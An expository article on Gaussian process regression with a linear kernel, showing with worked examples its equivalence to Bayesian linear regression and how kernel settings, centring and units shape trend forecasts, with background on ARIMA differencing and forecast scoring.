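# Gaussian process regression with a linear kernel: Bayesian linear regression and the modelling of trend in forecasts

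## Trends, Gaussian processes and ARIMA models in brief

Gaussian process regression estimates an unknown curve from noisy measurements, with a margin of uncertainty around the estimate. Forecasters apply it to quantities that change over time, such as prices or sales. The user's main choice is the kernel, a formula for how closely the curve's values at two moments are related. Under a linear kernel, every curve the model allows is a straight line, and the method is the same as Bayesian linear regression, which fits a line and attaches probabilities to its height and slope. Adding a linear kernel to a forecasting model therefore adds a straight-line trend with an uncertain slope. ARIMA models, a widely used family of forecasting methods, usually handle trend by describing the changes from one observation to the next instead of the observations themselves.

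### Time series, trend and stationarity

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity over time. One example in OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's online forecasting textbook, is the yearly price of a dozen eggs in the US, in constant dollars. We write y_t for the price in year t. The horizon of a forecast is the number of steps it reaches past the last observation, so a forecast of the egg price three years after the data end has a horizon of 3.

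A trend is a predictable, lasting rise or fall in the level of a series. *Time series components*, from a textbook on demand forecasting, distinguishes trends from abrupt shifts in level. A one-time rise in the egg price caused by a feed shortage is a shift. A rise is a trend only if one can reasonably expect a similar move in the next period, and trends and shifts are often hard to tell apart. Many series also have a seasonal pattern that repeats with the calendar, though yearly data cannot show one. Noise is the unpredictable scatter that remains. The Gaussian process models below treat noise as an independent, normally distributed error added to each observation, with mean zero and a variance called the noise variance.

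A series is stationary if its statistical properties, such as its mean and variance, do not change over time. The simplest example is white noise, a series of uncorrelated errors with constant mean and variance. The egg price is not stationary because it has a trend and a changing level. A stationary series can still fluctuate widely. The number of Canadian lynx furs traded each year by the Hudson Bay Company rose and fell sharply as the lynx population outgrew its food, collapsed and recovered. OTexts classes that series as stationary because nobody can predict the timing of the swings far ahead. Stationarity matters in practice because, according to Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing*, most statistical forecasting methods assume that some mathematical transformation will make the series at least roughly stationary.

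### From prior and posterior to Gaussian processes

Bayesian methods describe an unknown quantity with a probability distribution, called the prior before it is updated with the data and the posterior afterwards.

Suppose the unknown is a single number f, with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 4. A measurement of f gives 3, and the measurement error has variance 1. The posterior is then normal with mean 2.4 and variance 0.8. The estimate moves four fifths of the way from 0 to 3 because the prior variance is four fifths of the total variance of 5. It would move further if the prior variance were larger, and less far if the measurement were noisier.

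A Gaussian process extends this from one unknown number to an unknown function. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on the subject, defines it as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which are jointly normal. For a time series, this means that the function's values at any finite list of times follow a multivariate normal distribution. Two functions determine the process. The mean function m(t) gives the expected value at each time, and the kernel k(t, t'), also called the covariance function, gives the covariance between the values at times t and t'.

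Most users set the prior mean to zero everywhere. Corani, Benavoli and Zaffalon (2020), in *Time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes needs priors*, justify this by saying that nobody knows in advance whether the trend will lie above or below the average at a given point. If a different mean makes sense, one can subtract it from the data before fitting and add it back to the predictions.

Because the values are jointly normal, there are exact formulas for updating the process on data. Let y be the column of n observations, each equal to the function's value plus noise of variance σ². Let K be the n × n table of kernel values between the observation times, and k\* the column of kernel values between those times and a new time t\*. The posterior for the function at t\* is normal, with

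mean = k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(t\*, t\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k\*

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row, and multiplying by a matrix inverse, written ⁻¹, is like dividing by a number.

With one observation, the matrix inversion is ordinary division. The measurement is again 3, the prior variance 4 and the noise variance 1, so the divisor is 4 + 1 = 5. If the kernel gives a covariance of 2 between the function's values at the measured time and a later time, the predicted mean at the later time is 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 and the variance is 4 − 2 × 2/5 = 3.2. If the covariance were 0, the prediction would stay at the prior mean of 0 with variance 4. With a zero prior mean, the data can therefore influence a forecast only through the kernel.

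These formulas describe the underlying function. The next observation will also include noise, so its forecast variance is larger by σ², which gives 4.2 in the example. Rasmussen and Williams also point out that the predicted mean is a weighted sum of the observations, while the variance depends on the times of the observations but not their values. If the kernel and noise variance are fixed, a surprising run of data will therefore shift the forecast without widening its error band.

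### Kernels and their settings

Three kernels matter most for forecasting. The linear kernel, k(t, t') = intercept variance + slope variance × t × t', makes every function drawn from the process a straight line. The squared exponential (RBF) kernel, k(t, t') = s² exp(−(t − t')²/2ℓ²), produces smooth curves whose values stay strongly correlated over about one length-scale, ℓ. The periodic kernel produces functions that repeat exactly after a fixed period, which suits seasonal patterns.

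Kernels can be added together, and the sum describes a series made of independent parts. In *Gaussian Process Modeling of Time Series*, Kitagawa (2026) models the logarithm of a wholesale hardware series using the sum of all three kernels above. The fitted model separates the series into an upward straight line, smooth variation around that line and a regular seasonal pattern, each with its own uncertainty.

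The adjustable settings of a kernel, such as its variances and length-scale, are its hyperparameters. A common way to choose them, together with the noise variance, is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the observed data after averaging over all the functions the prior allows. Its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term improves as the settings fit the data better. The second, which contains the determinant of the matrix, penalizes flexibility, because a prior that spreads its probability over many possible data sets assigns less probability to each.

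Rasmussen and Williams show the trade-off on artificial data generated with a length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. When they set the length-scale to 0.3 and optimised the other settings, the noise estimate fell to 0.00005 and the curve bent sharply to fit neighbouring points. With a length-scale of 3, the noise estimate rose to 0.89, and a slowly varying curve attributed most of the variation to noise. The marginal likelihood clearly favoured the true settings over both. That is encouraging, but the kernel was already of the right type, which no one can assume with real data.

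### Differencing and ARIMA labels

The first difference of a series is the series of changes from one observation to the next, y′_t = y_t − y_{t−1}. For example, the values 5, 7, 8, 11 become 2, 1, 3, which is one value fewer. If a series climbs steadily, its changes scatter around a constant average, so differencing can make a series with a trend stationary. In an example from OTexts, Google's share price through 2015 is non-stationary, but its daily changes look much like white noise.

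If the changes are white noise with mean zero, the original series is a random walk. Each value is the previous value plus a random shock, and the best forecast at every horizon is the last observation, here 11. If the changes have a non-zero mean, the series is a random walk with drift, where the drift is the average change per step. The changes 2, 1 and 3 average 2, so the forecasts become 13, 15 and so on, rising in a straight line.

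If the changes are not stationary, the analyst takes differences again to get the change in the changes. OTexts says that more than two rounds are almost never needed, and warns against unnecessary rounds because they create correlations that the original series did not have.

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average, and the three numbers in an ARIMA(p, d, q) label follow the order of the name. The middle number d is how many times to difference the series. Of the other two, p is the number of past values of the differenced series in the equation and q is the number of past forecast errors. ARIMA(2, 1, 1), read aloud as "ARIMA two, one, one", stands for

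y′_t = c + φ₁y′_{t−1} + φ₂y′_{t−2} + θ₁ε_{t−1} + ε_t

The model differences the series once, then predicts each change from a constant, the two changes before it and the latest forecast error. The last term, ε_t, is the new, unpredictable error. "Integrated" refers to undoing the differencing by adding the predicted changes back up to recover the level.

| Label | Constant | Model |
|---|---|---|
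| ARIMA(0, 0, 0) | no | White noise |
| ARIMA(0, 1, 0) | no | Random walk: flat forecast |
| ARIMA(0, 1, 0) | yes | Random walk with drift: sloping forecast |
| ARIMA(p, 0, 0) | optional | Autoregression on the undifferenced series |

The ARIMA(p, d, q) label does not show whether the model includes a constant, c. An ARIMA(0, 1, 0) model forecasts a flat line without a constant and a rising line with a positive one, so anyone interested in trend has to check whether the fitted model includes drift. The constant equals the average change only when p is 0. In the ARIMA(2, 1, 1) above, the average change is c divided by (1 − φ₁ − φ₂), and most R software writes the model in terms of that average. Automatic programs choose d using statistical tests.

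### Measuring forecast accuracy

To compare methods, researchers usually hold back the end of a series, forecast it and score the result. Three measures are common.

- The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between forecast and outcome, ignoring sign; lower is better.
- The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the absolute error to a whole forecast distribution: it is ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, where F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than z and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual outcome y is no higher than z and 0 otherwise; lower is better.
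- The test log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome, usually averaged over the held-back data; higher is better.

Two normal forecasts are both centred on 10, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the outcome is 8. The absolute error is 2 for both. The CRPS is about 1.2 for the wider forecast and 1.7 for the narrower one. The log-likelihoods are about −2.1 and −8.2, a much heavier penalty for being confidently wrong. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2017) explains that the CRPS and log-likelihood are fair to use because they are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the distribution they believe.

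Kitagawa fitted models to 70 of the 155 observations in the hardware series and scored them on the other 85 by test log-likelihood, summed instead of averaged. The full model scored 72.6. Removing the periodic kernel lowered the score to −24.9, but removing the linear kernel lowered it only to 66.8, because the squared exponential kernel could follow the rise on its own. The test measured how well the models filled gaps, since the 70 observations came from all along the series and nearly every missing point had data on both sides. A trend term may matter more in a forecast, which has data on one side only, so any continued rise or fall has to come from the model. Each way of building in that movement makes its own assumptions about the series.

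## Why a linear kernel gives Bayesian linear regression

A straight line is the simplest way to continue a rise or fall past the end of the data, and a model can represent an uncertain line in two ways. Bayesian linear regression uses an explicit equation for the line, while a Gaussian process with a linear kernel specifies only the covariance between the values at any two times. Both define the same probability distribution, so they give the same forecasts from the same data.

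Rasmussen and Williams call working with the coefficients the weight-space view, and working with the function's values the function-space view. Below, we use the plainer names "coefficient route" and "function route".

### From an uncertain line to the linear kernel

Suppose that each observation is a point on a line plus noise:

y = a + bt + ε

Here a is the intercept (the height at time zero), b is the slope and ε is independent normal noise with variance σ². The priors on a and b are independent and normal, with mean zero and variances v_a and v_b. The line without the noise is f(t) = a + bt.

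The value of f at any time is a fixed combination of the same two normal variables. Any finite set of such values is therefore jointly normal, so f is a Gaussian process. The mean is zero everywhere because a and b both have mean zero. That leaves the covariance, which for variables with mean zero is the expected product:

Cov(f(t), f(t')) = E[(a + bt)(a + bt')]

= E[a²] + (t + t')E[ab] + tt'E[b²]

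= v_a + v_b tt'

The middle term is zero because a and b are independent, which leaves the linear kernel. Neal (1997), in *Monte Carlo Implementation of Gaussian Process Models for Bayesian Regression and Classification*, does the same calculation for a regression on several inputs and gets one product term per input, each with its own variance. If a and b had a prior covariance c, the kernel would also contain the term c(t + t'). Leaving that term out means assuming that the height at time zero gives no information about the slope.

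With both variances equal to 1, the covariance between the values at times 1 and 2 is 1 + 2 = 3. Between times −1 and 2 it is 1 − 2 = −1. This covariance is negative because the line's height at time 0 is uncertain but likely to be near zero, so a line that is high at time 2 probably slopes upwards and is probably low at time −1.

### From the linear kernel back to a line

Conversely, every function drawn from a Gaussian process with mean zero and a linear kernel is a straight line. *Monotonicity and Double Descent in Uncertainty Estimation with Gaussian Processes* (2022) states the equivalence for a kernel without the intercept term and derives the converse from Mercer's theorem, a general result about expanding kernels into simpler functions. A more elementary argument is enough for a line.

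Start with the kernel alone and define two quantities from the process: a = f(0) and b = f(1) − f(0). The kernel gives their variances and covariance:

Var(a) = k(0, 0) = v_a

Var(b) = k(1, 1) − 2k(0, 1) + k(0, 0) = v_b

Cov(a, b) = k(0, 1) − k(0, 0) = 0

Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so a and b have exactly the priors of the regression model. It remains to check that f(t) equals a + bt at every other time t. The kernel gives Cov(f(t), a) = v_a and Cov(f(t), b) = v_b t, so the covariance of f(t) with a + bt is v_a + v_b t². Both f(t) and a + bt also have that same variance. The variance of the gap between them is therefore

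Var(f(t) − a − bt) = (v_a + v_b t²) + (v_a + v_b t²) − 2(v_a + v_b t²) = 0

A normal variable with mean zero and variance zero is always zero, so the process has no room to depart from the line.

The same fact shows up in the covariance matrix. For times 0, 1 and 2, with both variances equal to 1, the matrix is

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

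The bottom row is twice the middle row minus the top row, which corresponds to f(2) = 2f(1) − f(0). The third value adds nothing that the other two do not already determine. More generally, let X be the matrix with a column of ones and a column of observation times, and let S be the 2 × 2 matrix with v_a and v_b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

K = XSXᵀ

Because X has only two columns, the rank of K, which is its number of linearly independent rows, is at most two. The rank is exactly two if the data cover at least two different times and both variances are positive. With a thousand observation times, K would have a million entries but still have rank two.

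Two noise-free values therefore fix the whole function. If f(1) = 3 and f(3) = 7, the slope is 2, the height at time zero is 1, and f(100) is 201 with no uncertainty. *Gaussian Processes and Kernels*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, calls such a process "degenerate (boring)" for that reason. Noisy observations do not fix the line exactly. The noise also makes the arithmetic possible, since K has no inverse for three or more times but K + σ²I always has one.

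### The posterior for the height and slope

Both routes can be followed by hand on a small data set. The observations are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 at times −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the task is to forecast the value at time 5, a horizon of 3. The observations have mean 5. Subtracting it leaves −3, −2, 0, 1 and 4, which suits a prior centred on zero, and the 5 is added back to the forecast at the end. The intercept, slope and noise variances all equal 1.

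Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of a and b by the density of the data given a and b. In logarithms, for any data set, this is

log p(a, b | y) = −Σ(y_i − a − bt_i)²/2σ² − a²/2v_a − b²/2v_b + constant

The right-hand side is quadratic in a and b, so the posterior is normal. Collecting the squared and linear terms gives its covariance matrix, A⁻¹, and its mean:

A = XᵀX/σ² + S⁻¹

mean = A⁻¹Xᵀy/σ²

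The matrix A is only 2 × 2. Its diagonal entries are n/σ² + 1/v_a for the height and Σt²/σ² + 1/v_b for the slope, and both off-diagonal entries are Σt/σ². Each diagonal entry is the information in the data plus the information in the prior, with information measured as one over a variance.

In the example the times sum to zero, so the off-diagonal entries are zero and the height and slope can be estimated separately. With n = 5, the sums needed are Σt² = 10, Σy = 0 and Σty = 17.

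- The height has precision 5 + 1 = 6, so its posterior mean is 0/6 = 0 and its variance is 1/6.
- The slope has precision 10 + 1 = 11, so its posterior mean is 17/11, about 1.55, and its variance is 1/11.

Ordinary least squares, which has no prior, would give a slope of 17/10 = 1.7. The prior pulls the estimate slightly towards zero.

To forecast, put the posterior into a + bt at t = 5 and restore the mean:

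forecast mean = 5 + 0 + 5 × 17/11 ≈ 12.73

variance of the line = 1/6 + 5²/11 ≈ 0.17 + 2.27 = 2.44

Most of the variance comes from the slope, because any error in the slope is multiplied by five at time 5. A new observation would also contain noise, which raises the variance to 3.44. The standard deviation is about 1.85, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 9.1 to 16.4.

Centring the prior on the average of the same data is not strictly correct, because it treats the 5 as if it had been known in advance. The effect here is slight. With no prior information about the height, the variance of the line at time 5 would be 2.47 instead of 2.44.

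The posterior mean has another well-known description. Finding the a and b with the highest posterior density is the same as minimising

Σ(y_i − a − bt_i)² + σ²a²/v_a + σ²b²/v_b

which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, or ridge regression. Rasmussen and Williams warn against reading too much into this. A Bayesian forecast averages over all possible lines, weighted by their posterior probability, and it agrees with the forecast from the single most probable line only because the posterior is symmetric and the model is linear. Gundersen, in *Comparing Kernel Ridge with Gaussian Process Regression*, works through the kernel version of ridge regression and finds that its prediction equals the Gaussian process mean when the penalty equals the noise variance. Ridge regression stops at that prediction. The Gaussian process also supplies a variance and a marginal likelihood for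 choosing the settings.

### The same forecast from the kernel

The function route applies the general prediction formulas for Gaussian processes, which contain no slope, to the same data. With all three variances equal to 1, the covariance between the function values at t and t' is 1 + tt', and the noise adds 1 to each diagonal entry of K to give K + σ²I.

| Time | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Covariance with f(5) |
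|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −9 |
| −1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The formula for the mean first asks for (K + σ²I)⁻¹y, the column of numbers that the 5 × 5 matrix turns into the centred observations. The solution is 1/11, −5/11, 0, −6/11 and 10/11. The top row confirms it for the earliest observation:

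(6 × 1 + 3 × (−5) + 1 × 0 − 1 × (−6) − 3 × 10)/11 = −33/11 = −3

Multiplying the solution by the last column of the table and adding up gives the forecast, before restoring the mean:

(−9 × 1 − 4 × (−5) + 1 × 0 + 6 × (−6) + 11 × 10)/11 = 85/11 ≈ 7.73

Adding 5 gives 12.73, as before. The prior variance at time 5 is 1 + 25 = 26. Conditioning on the data reduces it by about 23.56 to 2.44, which also matches.

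Rearranging the same calculation gives the forecast as a weighted sum of the centred observations, with weights of about −0.74, −0.29, 0.17, 0.62 and 1.08 from earliest to latest. The early weights are negative because a higher value at the start of the series would flatten the line and so lower it at time 5. The calculation has no explicit slope term, so this behaviour comes from the covariances alone.

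The 5 × 5 matrix K also has a rank of only 2. Multiplying K by the column of times gives 10 times that column, and multiplying it by a column of ones gives a column of fives. Multiplying it by any pattern at right angles to both, such as a zigzag around the line, gives zero. The fitted values therefore keep 10/11 of the sloping pattern in the data, 5/6 of the constant pattern and none of the rest. Rasmussen and Williams define the effective number of parameters of such a fit as the sum of these fractions, which is about 1.74 here, compared with 2 for an ordinary least-squares line.

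### Why the two routes always agree

The agreement does not depend on the convenient numbers. Let x\* be the column (1, t\*), so that the line at time t\* is x\*ᵀ multiplied by the column of coefficients. The coefficient route then gives

mean = x\*ᵀA⁻¹Xᵀy/σ²

variance = x\*ᵀA⁻¹x\*

For the function route, the linear kernel makes K = XSXᵀ, k\* = XSx\* and k(t\*, t\*) = x\*ᵀSx\*. Putting these into the general formulas gives

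mean = x\*ᵀSXᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = x\*ᵀSx\* − x\*ᵀSXᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹XSx\*

The formulas for the mean look different because one inverts a 2 × 2 matrix and the other an n × n matrix. To connect them, Rasmussen and Williams multiply A by SXᵀ:

ASXᵀ = (XᵀX/σ² + S⁻¹)SXᵀ = XᵀXSXᵀ/σ² + Xᵀ = Xᵀ(K + σ²I)/σ²

Multiplying on the left by A⁻¹ and on the right by (K + σ²I)⁻¹ leaves

SXᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹ = A⁻¹Xᵀ/σ²

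This is one form of what Gundersen calls the push-through identity, because it moves X from one side of an inverse to the other, which changes the size of the inverse. Applying it to the function route's mean directly gives the coefficient route's mean.

For the variance, Rasmussen and Williams use a standard result called the matrix inversion lemma, but the identity above is already enough. Substituting it into the function route's variance gives

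x\*ᵀ[S − A⁻¹(XᵀX/σ²)S]x\*

The definition of A gives XᵀX/σ² = A − S⁻¹. The bracket is then S − A⁻¹(A − S⁻¹)S, which simplifies to A⁻¹, so the variances agree too.

Both descriptions also give the same marginal likelihood, because under each the data are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance K + σ²I. Its logarithm for the five centred observations is about −8.55. The determinant in the formula can also be computed from the smaller matrix, since |K + σ²I| equals σ²ⁿ|S||A|, which here is 6 × 11 = 66. A program that sets the variances by maximising the marginal likelihood will therefore get the same values with either description.

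The two versions can still give slightly different answers when computed, for numerical reasons. *Kernel-, mean- and noise-marginalised Gaussian processes for exoplanet transits and H₀ inference* (2023) proves the equivalence for this kernel and compares the two versions on astronomical data. Each version was used to estimate the present expansion rate of the universe, which is the intercept of a line fitted to measurements at different redshifts. The linear kernel gave 62.1 ± 7.2 kilometres per second per megaparsec, and an explicit line gave 61.3 ± 7.1. The logarithms of the marginal likelihood, averaged over the hyperparameters, were −132.8 ± 0.3 and −132.36 ± 0.12 respectively. Both calculations used random sampling, and according to the paper, more thorough sampling would bring the results closer.

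### What each route costs

For a straight line, working with the coefficients takes far less computation. A has four entries however long the series is, and a computer can find them in one pass through the data. With the variances fixed, the forecast depends on the observations only through n, Σt, Σt², Σy and Σty. When a new observation arrives, a program can update these five totals and discard the observation.

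With n observations, the function-space approach has to build and factorise an n × n matrix. Rasmussen and Williams report that the usual factorisation takes n³/6 operations, which is about 170 million for 1,000 observations and eight times as many for 2,000. The matrix has n² entries, so 10,000 observations require storing 100 million numbers. Neal calls the procedure "unnecessarily expensive" for simple regression and recommends the standard method instead.

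The function route can also lose numerical accuracy if the intercept variance is large. Neal (1998), in *Regression and Classification Using Gaussian Process Priors*, explains that rounding errors grow with the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. That ratio is 11 in the five-point example, but it would be about five million if the intercept variance were one million. Neal suggests shifting the data to a mean of about zero, as in the example, so that the model doesn't need a large intercept variance.

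The coefficient route inverts a matrix with one row per coefficient, and the function route inverts one with one row per observation, so *Gaussian Processes and Kernels* recommends the function route when the coefficients outnumber the observations. A trend has two coefficients and almost any series has more than two observations, so saving computation is not a reason to use a linear kernel for a trend by itself. The kernel form is useful because the prediction formulas stay the same when the kernel changes, so a forecaster can add the linear kernel to other kernels without deriving a new method.

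### Other fixed functions

The proof uses the line only through the column (1, t). Replacing it with any fixed list of functions of time, φ(t), gives the model f(t) = φ(t)ᵀw, where w is a column of normal coefficients with mean zero and covariance matrix S. The kernel becomes

k(t, t') = φ(t)ᵀSφ(t')

and every step above goes through with the new functions in place of 1 and t. Statisticians call these basis functions.

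With the functions 1, t and t² and independent coefficients, the kernel is v₀ + v₁tt' + v₂t²t'², and every function drawn from the process is a parabola. Three noise-free values at different times fix it. A seasonal wave works in the same way. Take the functions cos ωt and sin ωt, where ω is a known frequency, and give their coefficients independent priors with the same variance v. The kernel is then

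v(cos ωt cos ωt' + sin ωt sin ωt') = v cos(ω(t − t'))

Every draw is a wave of that frequency with its own height and timing. The frequency ω has to be known or held constant while fitting, because if it were one of the unknowns, the model would no longer be linear in them and the exact formulas would not apply.

A kernel also corresponds to a set of basis functions, but the set may have to be infinite. Rasmussen and Williams show that Gaussian process regression with the squared exponential kernel is equivalent to Bayesian linear regression on infinitely many basis functions. The kernel's covariance matrix has full rank for any finite set of distinct times, so knowing the function's values at those times still leaves uncertainty about its value at any other time. No finite matrix A exists for this kernel, so exact predictions have to use the function route.

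In practice, researchers often truncate the list. *ALPaCA vs. GP-based Prior Learning* (2020) notes that a large enough finite set can approximate kernels of this type, and *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes finite sets as the normal way to use the coefficient view. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) prefers that view for representing errors inside non-linear computer models, where a finite set of coefficients is easier to work with. The linear kernel needs no approximation because its list has only two functions.

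### Who first set out the result

Gaussian process prediction has no clear first discoverer. Rasmussen and Williams trace its basic theory to work on time series by Norbert Wiener and Andrey Kolmogorov in the 1940s, and mention related work by the Danish astronomer T. N. Thiele from 1880. For regression in general, they credit Anthony O'Hagan, who presented the prediction formulas in 1978 and applied them to several problems with one input.

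O'Hagan's paper also contains a more general form of the idea behind the equivalence. Three years earlier, Blight and Ott had combined a polynomial regression with a Gaussian process for whatever the polynomial left unexplained. Rasmussen and Williams follow O'Hagan in giving the coefficients of such a regression a normal prior and averaging over them. The result is a single Gaussian process whose kernel has an extra term of the form φ(t)ᵀSφ(t'). If the model contains only the basis functions 1 and t, that term is the linear kernel. Rasmussen and Williams do not claim that O'Hagan was the first to prove the linear case.

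The link with ridge regression is older. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) cites a 1970 paper by Kimeldorf and Wahba for the result that the posterior mean equals the kernel ridge estimate. This result covers only the prediction, not its uncertainty.

The equivalence became a standard way to introduce Gaussian processes in the 1990s, when machine-learning researchers adopted them. Williams (1995), in *Regression with Gaussian Processes*, came to Gaussian processes from neural networks, whose priors over functions are too complicated for exact Bayesian calculations. Williams (1999), in *Prediction with Gaussian processes*, starts from Bayesian linear regression and reaches Gaussian processes "by a change of viewpoint", from priors over parameters to priors over functions. Neal was surprised that most Bayesians had made so little use of such a simple idea, and suspected that they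 were confusing the properties of the unknown function with those of its best prediction. That confusion can hardly arise with a linear kernel, because the possible functions and the predicted mean are all straight lines.

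## What the kernel's settings assume about the slope

In the five-point example, the variances of the intercept, slope and noise were all 1, time zero was in the middle of the observations, and the observations were one unit of time apart. Changing any of these choices can change the forecast of 12.73, even if the data stay the same.

### How the slope variance shrinks the slope

The slope variance, v_b, describes which slopes the forecaster finds plausible before seeing the data. A value of 0.1 puts 95% of the prior probability on slopes between about −0.62 and 0.62 per time step, while a value of 100 widens that range to about −20 to 20. The prior is centred on zero, so it treats rises and falls as equally likely. In *Bayesian Linear Regression*, Gundersen compares a prior of this kind to a null hypothesis of no relationship, which the data have to overturn.

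With the noise variance at 1, the estimated slope in the example is 17/(10 + 1/v_b), which gives the following forecasts.

| Slope variance | Ridge penalty | Slope | Forecast at time 5 | 95% interval for a new observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.85 | 9.25 | 6.2 to 12.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.55 | 12.73 | 9.1 to 16.4 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.70 | 13.49 | 9.7 to 17.2 |
| Least squares | 0 | 1.70 | 13.50 | 9.7 to 17.3 |

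When time zero is at the centre of the data, the general rule is

estimated slope = least-squares slope × v_b/(v_b + σ²/Σt²)

The error in the least-squares slope has variance σ²/Σt², here 0.1. A prior slope variance of 0.1 therefore gives the prior and the data equal weight, which halves the estimated slope from 1.7 to 0.85. It also narrows the interval around the forecast so much that the least-squares forecast of 13.5 falls outside it. If the series is rising at 1.7 per step, a forecaster who sets the slope variance too low gets a forecast that is too low and an interval that is too narrow.

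The ridge penalty in the table is σ²/v_b, the number that multiplies b² in the penalised least-squares problem. Only this ratio affects the slope. Doubling the noise, slope and intercept variances together leaves every point forecast unchanged but doubles its variance. With ridge regression, one can therefore choose a good penalty without deciding how noisy the data are, but one needs the noise variance to get an interval.

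The slope also shrinks less when the data determine it more precisely. *Regression* illustrates this with a line fitted to three points, where both coefficients have a prior variance of 1. The data determine the slope much better than the intercept, so the intercept moves towards zero and the slope hardly changes. In a time series, the slope's precision rises quickly with length. For n observations one step apart, the sum of squared distances from the average time is n(n² − 1)/12, which is 10 for five observations, 82.5 for ten and about 10,400 for fifty. With a prior variance of 0.1 for the slope and a noise variance of 1, the model keeps 50% of the least-squares slope for five observations, 89% for ten and 99.9% for fifty. The prior variance of the slope therefore matters most for short or very noisy series.

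### Where time zero falls

*Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) calls a kernel stationary if it depends only on the difference between its two inputs. The squared exponential kernel is stationary, so adding 100 to every time leaves the covariances unchanged. The linear kernel is not stationary, and if the intercept and slope variances are both 1, the same shift raises the covariance between times 1 and 2 from 3 to 10,303.

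Forecasts can change for the same reason. Suppose the five observations have times 1 to 5 instead of −2 to 2, so the time to forecast is 8 instead of 5. The average of 5 is still subtracted from the values, and all three variances are still 1. The estimated slope falls from 1.55 to 0.92 and the forecast from 12.73 to 10.05, although the data are the same.

The intercept prior causes the change. In the penalised least-squares problem, the penalty on a has the same effect as one extra observation of zero (5 on the original scale) at time zero, with noise variance v_a. When time zero is in the middle of the data, this imaginary observation agrees with the average height of the data and has no effect on the slope. When time zero comes before the data, the imaginary observation lies above the rising line and flattens it. The flattening is far worse with calendar years. If the observations are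 from 2021 to 2025, the imaginary observation is in the year 0, and any line that passes close to both it and the data is almost flat. The forecast for 2028 is then 5.00, with no visible trend.

A large enough intercept variance removes the problem, because it makes the imaginary observation too noisy to affect the slope much. With calendar years, an intercept variance of 40 million would bring the slope back to 1.53. Subtracting the average time from every date is simpler and avoids rounding errors.

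The alternative is a kernel with a centre parameter c, which does the subtraction itself. Duvenaud, in *The Kernel Cookbook*, gives the form

k(t, t') = v_a + v_b(t − c)(t' − c)

Here v_a is the variance of the line's height at time c instead of time zero. Multiplying out the brackets shows that this is a linear kernel with an intercept variance of v_a + v_b c² and a prior covariance of −v_b c between the slope and the height at time zero. This covariance allows a steep line to be far from zero at time zero. The lines all meet at time c only if v_a is zero, although Duvenaud describes c as the point through which they all pass.

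Software packages differ in which of these parameters they include. The linear kernels in GPyTorch and GPflow, two Python libraries, have a slope variance but no intercept variance or centre, so every line passes through zero at time zero. GPflow users can add an intercept by choosing the polynomial kernel with degree 1, which has an offset. In scikit-learn, another Python library, *sklearn.gaussian_process.kernels.DotProduct* has an adjustable intercept variance but fixes the slope variance at 1. To get a different slope variance, the user has to multiply the whole kernel by a constant or rescale time. Kitagawa and the R function *lin* use a centre without an intercept variance.

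For the example, with times 1 to 5, the average of 5 subtracted and every variance in the kernel equal to 1, these versions give

| Kernel | Slope | Forecast at time 8 |
|---|---|---|
| tt' | 0.30 | 7.43 |
| 1 + tt' | 0.92 | 10.05 |
| (t − 3)(t' − 3) | 1.55 | 12.73 |
| 1 + (t − 3)(t' − 3) | 1.55 | 12.73 |

The last two agree because the least-squares line always passes through the average time and average value, which here are time 3 and zero. The version without an intercept variance treats the line's height at time 3 as known exactly, which lowers the line's variance at time 8 from 2.44 to 2.27. If the series is not close to its prior mean at the chosen centre, this version forces the line through the wrong point.

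### Units of time and of the values

A slope is a change in value per unit of time, so a slope variance has no meaning until both units are known. A slope of b per year is b/12 per month, so a slope variance of 1 with time measured in years is equivalent to 1/144, or about 0.007, with time measured in months.

Changing the unit of time while leaving the setting at 1 changes the model. With time zero in the middle of the data, the estimated slope in the example is 1.55 per year if the unit is a year. If the unit is a month, the estimate is equivalent to 1.70 per year, because a setting of 1 then allows slopes 12 times as steep. If the unit is a decade, the estimate is 0.15 per year and the forecast falls to 5.77.

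The variances also depend on the units of the values being modelled. Converting a price from dollars to cents multiplies every slope by 100, so the slope variance must rise by a factor of 10,000 to describe the same belief. The intercept and noise variances must rise by the same factor.

Many analysts standardise the data first. For robot-arm data, *Regression* rescales the inputs to mean zero and variance one and subtracts the mean from the outputs. If both times and values have mean zero and variance one, the least-squares slope equals the correlation between them, so it lies between −1 and 1. A slope variance of 1 is then a mild assumption for any series. In the example, the correlation is 0.98, and a slope variance of 1 on the standardised scale equals 3 on the original scale. With the noise variance converted as well, the slope is 1.65 in the original units.

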